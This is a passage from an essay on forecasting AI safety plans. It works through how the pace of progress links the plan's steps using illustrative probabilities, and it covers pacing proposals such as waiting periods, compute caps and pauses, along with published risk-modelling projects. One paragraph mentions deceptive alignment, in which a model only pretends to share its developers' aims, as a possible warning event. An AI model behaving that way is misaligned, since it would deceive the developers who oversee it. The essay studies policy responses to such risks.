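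The companies' incentives may also change as they succeed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

Early success might also make people complacent. If the first research systems seem well aligned, developers may see less reason to wait. Suppose an early success lowers their chance of taking enough time from 60% to 50%, and every other step stays at 60%. The plan's chance of success then falls from 13% to 11%. There is little evidence about how strong this effect would be among AI developers. The studies of helmets and car safety suggest that people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, but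 seldom enough to cancel the benefit.

A visible accident could have the opposite effect. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* argues that one very convincing demonstration of something like deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, could greatly strengthen the case for standards and monitoring. This claim rests on an argument about how people would react rather than on measurement. Carlsmith and Soares drew opposite lessons from past disasters.

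The plan can still succeed after such an accident. If the accident happens in a laboratory or involves a weaker system, every developer may learn of the danger while there is still time to act. If the system already runs much of a company's research, the warning could come too late.

Fast progress can itself be a warning. Amodei gave the drastic speed of AI's progress since the summer as one of two reasons for his September essay, so fast progress had made at least one developer more willing to slow down. The Speaker's reply suggests that it does not affect everyone this way.

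### The plan in illustrative numbers

Invented numbers can show which of these links matter most. Suppose the pace is equally likely to be slow or fast. Each step has a 90% chance at a slow pace and a 30% chance at a fast one, and the steps are independent once the pace is known. Each step's marginal probability is still 60%, but all four succeed 33% of the time:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.332

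Now suppose the last step responds the other way, because a slow pace lets more rivals catch up. It has a 30% chance at a slow pace and a 90% chance at a fast one. The plan's chance is then 12%, slightly less than the 13% from multiplying the marginals:

0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ × 0.9 = 0.122

The table also shows what happens if something raises the chance of a slow pace from 50% to 60%.

| Effect of a slow pace | Plan's chance if a slow pace is 50% likely | Plan's chance if a slow pace is 60% likely |
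|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| Helps all four steps | 33% | 40% |
| Helps the first three and does not affect rivals | 23% | 27% |
| Helps the first three but makes rivals harder to restrain | 12% | 14% |

When a slow pace helps every step, making a slow pace more likely raises each step's marginal probability by six percentage points and the plan's chance of success by 6.5. Raising only one step's chance by six points, whatever the pace, would add 2.3 points to the plan's chance. Doing this for all four steps would add about 10 points, but it would take four separate improvements instead of one.

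These comparisons don't account for how hard each change would be to make, and slowing down a worldwide industry may be much harder than improving one kind of safety research. The result also depends heavily on how rivals respond. If they become harder to restrain, the same increase in the chance of a slow pace adds only 1.9 points.

An international agreement could change that response. If an agreement raised the rivals' chance of being careful at a slow pace from 30% to 90% in the bottom row of the table, the plan's chance of success would rise from 12% to 34%. An agreement is therefore worth most to someone who expects a slowdown by one country to help its rivals, as long as it is achievable.

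This also explains how the link between the pace of progress and the last step can be either positive or negative. A forecaster who asks only whether progress will be slow combines two very different futures. Progress may slow because one company or country stops, in which case its rivals gain ground, or because all of them signed an agreement, in which case the slowdown is evidence that the rivals are cooperating.

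### How much time the pacing proposals would buy

Amodei's main proposal for limiting the pace is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding.

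Lifland and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this would delay two milestones. They assumed the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which they considered generous.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
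| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide distributions. The simulation estimates how much time a rule would add, but it doesn't estimate how much safer that time would make the transition. To estimate that, a forecaster still needs to know how long the safety work will take and what the developers will do while they wait.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it is far too short. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude models once AI begins to improve itself quickly, so waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days in total. Lifland and colleagues are less dismissive, because the wait would also give the company practice with this kind of rule.

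A long pause in one activity can matter less than a short pause in another. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of a model's training) would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. Researchers could use most of that time to make progress elsewhere.

Lifland and colleagues prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei puts more weight on letting the government block a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule depends more on government competence than a cap does, because officials must judge how dangerous a model is. The critics doubt that the science of risk assessment is good enough yet, but they still want governments to have this power because otherwise companies would make the same judgment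 about their own products.

The largest disagreement is about whether to pause. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

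Their plan has a second route if the negotiations fail, so not every step has to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for planning this way, starting with several broad scenarios before filling in the details of any one. Its preferred example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who considered four scenarios and favoured building the ability to switch off and halt AI development. According to the essay, that strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

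A second route gives less protection if it needs the same conditions as the first. Suppose the four-step plan has a 33% chance of success, and governments could still try to halt development in time if it failed. If a halt had a 30% chance of working, independently of the plan, the chance that one or the other would succeed would be 53%. But the conditions that allow a slow pace might also make a halt possible. If a halt had a 55% chance of working at a slow pace and 5% at a fast one, the combined chance would fall to 45%.

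### Three published models of linked steps

In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022) tried to model the whole debate about AI risk as one network. Each node is a claim or an uncertain quantity, such as whether AI progress will suddenly accelerate, and each arrow shows that one node affects another. Separate parts of the network cover the routes to highly capable AI, the speed of progress, the effects of safety research and the ways people could lose control.

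A network of this kind makes it practical to include dependence. A forecaster who assumes nothing about how four steps are related needs 15 probabilities to describe them fully. If the steps depend only on whether the pace is slow or fast, nine are enough, one for the pace and two for each step. Ten steps require 1,023 probabilities without that assumption and 21 with it.

The project's main result was the map, along with software that could hold probabilities. Clarke and colleagues did not estimate the overall risk. The network can help two people find the claim on which they disagree, but it has so many nodes that they would have to supply many conditional probabilities for which nobody has good evidence. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and if the network wrongly omitted a link between the pace and the behaviour of rivals, more careful estimates for the other nodes would not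 reveal the mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a smaller kind of network called a conditional tree. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events in the coming years would change their minds about the risk from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, depending on how each event turned out. The researchers used these forecasts to measure how informative each question was. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

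In the version of the four-step plan with a 33% chance of success, learning that the pace will be slow raises the forecast to 66%, and learning that it will be fast lowers it to 0.8%. Either answer changes the forecast by about 32 points, while learning whether the first step succeeded changes it by 27 points on average. A forecaster with time for only one question should therefore ask about the pace.

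The study's evidence is narrow, because the measure rests on the judgments of eight people forecasting an outcome decades away. They also had to imagine how their views would change, which Yudkowsky thought people do badly. An informative event may also not be worth trying to bring about. For example, a government's decision to fund a safety institute might be good evidence that the government is competent, even if the institute itself makes little difference.

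In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) asked how likely humanity is to get most of the value it realistically could, assuming it survives. In one of their arguments, a future's value is like a product of many factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and how they use resources beyond Earth. A serious mistake in any one factor could then lose most of the value, even if everything else went well. They concluded that a mostly great future is a narrow target.

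Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only 3% of its maximum. The chance that the product exceeds half its maximum is about 0.08%.

The main objection is that the factors may share causes. A society that reasons carefully about ethics and lets people correct its mistakes would probably do better on many of them. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, the average product rises to 17% of the maximum, and the chance of exceeding half the maximum rises to 13%. *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, addresses part of this objection by considering whether people might come to agree on what is good, or bargain their way to a future that satisfies several moral views.

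Dependence could also make matters worse. If a small group took control of the world, it might apply the same moral mistake to every factor, or it might reason well and get nearly all of them right. The factors would then rise and fall together, which improves the average outcome but makes the outcome depend much more on who that group is.
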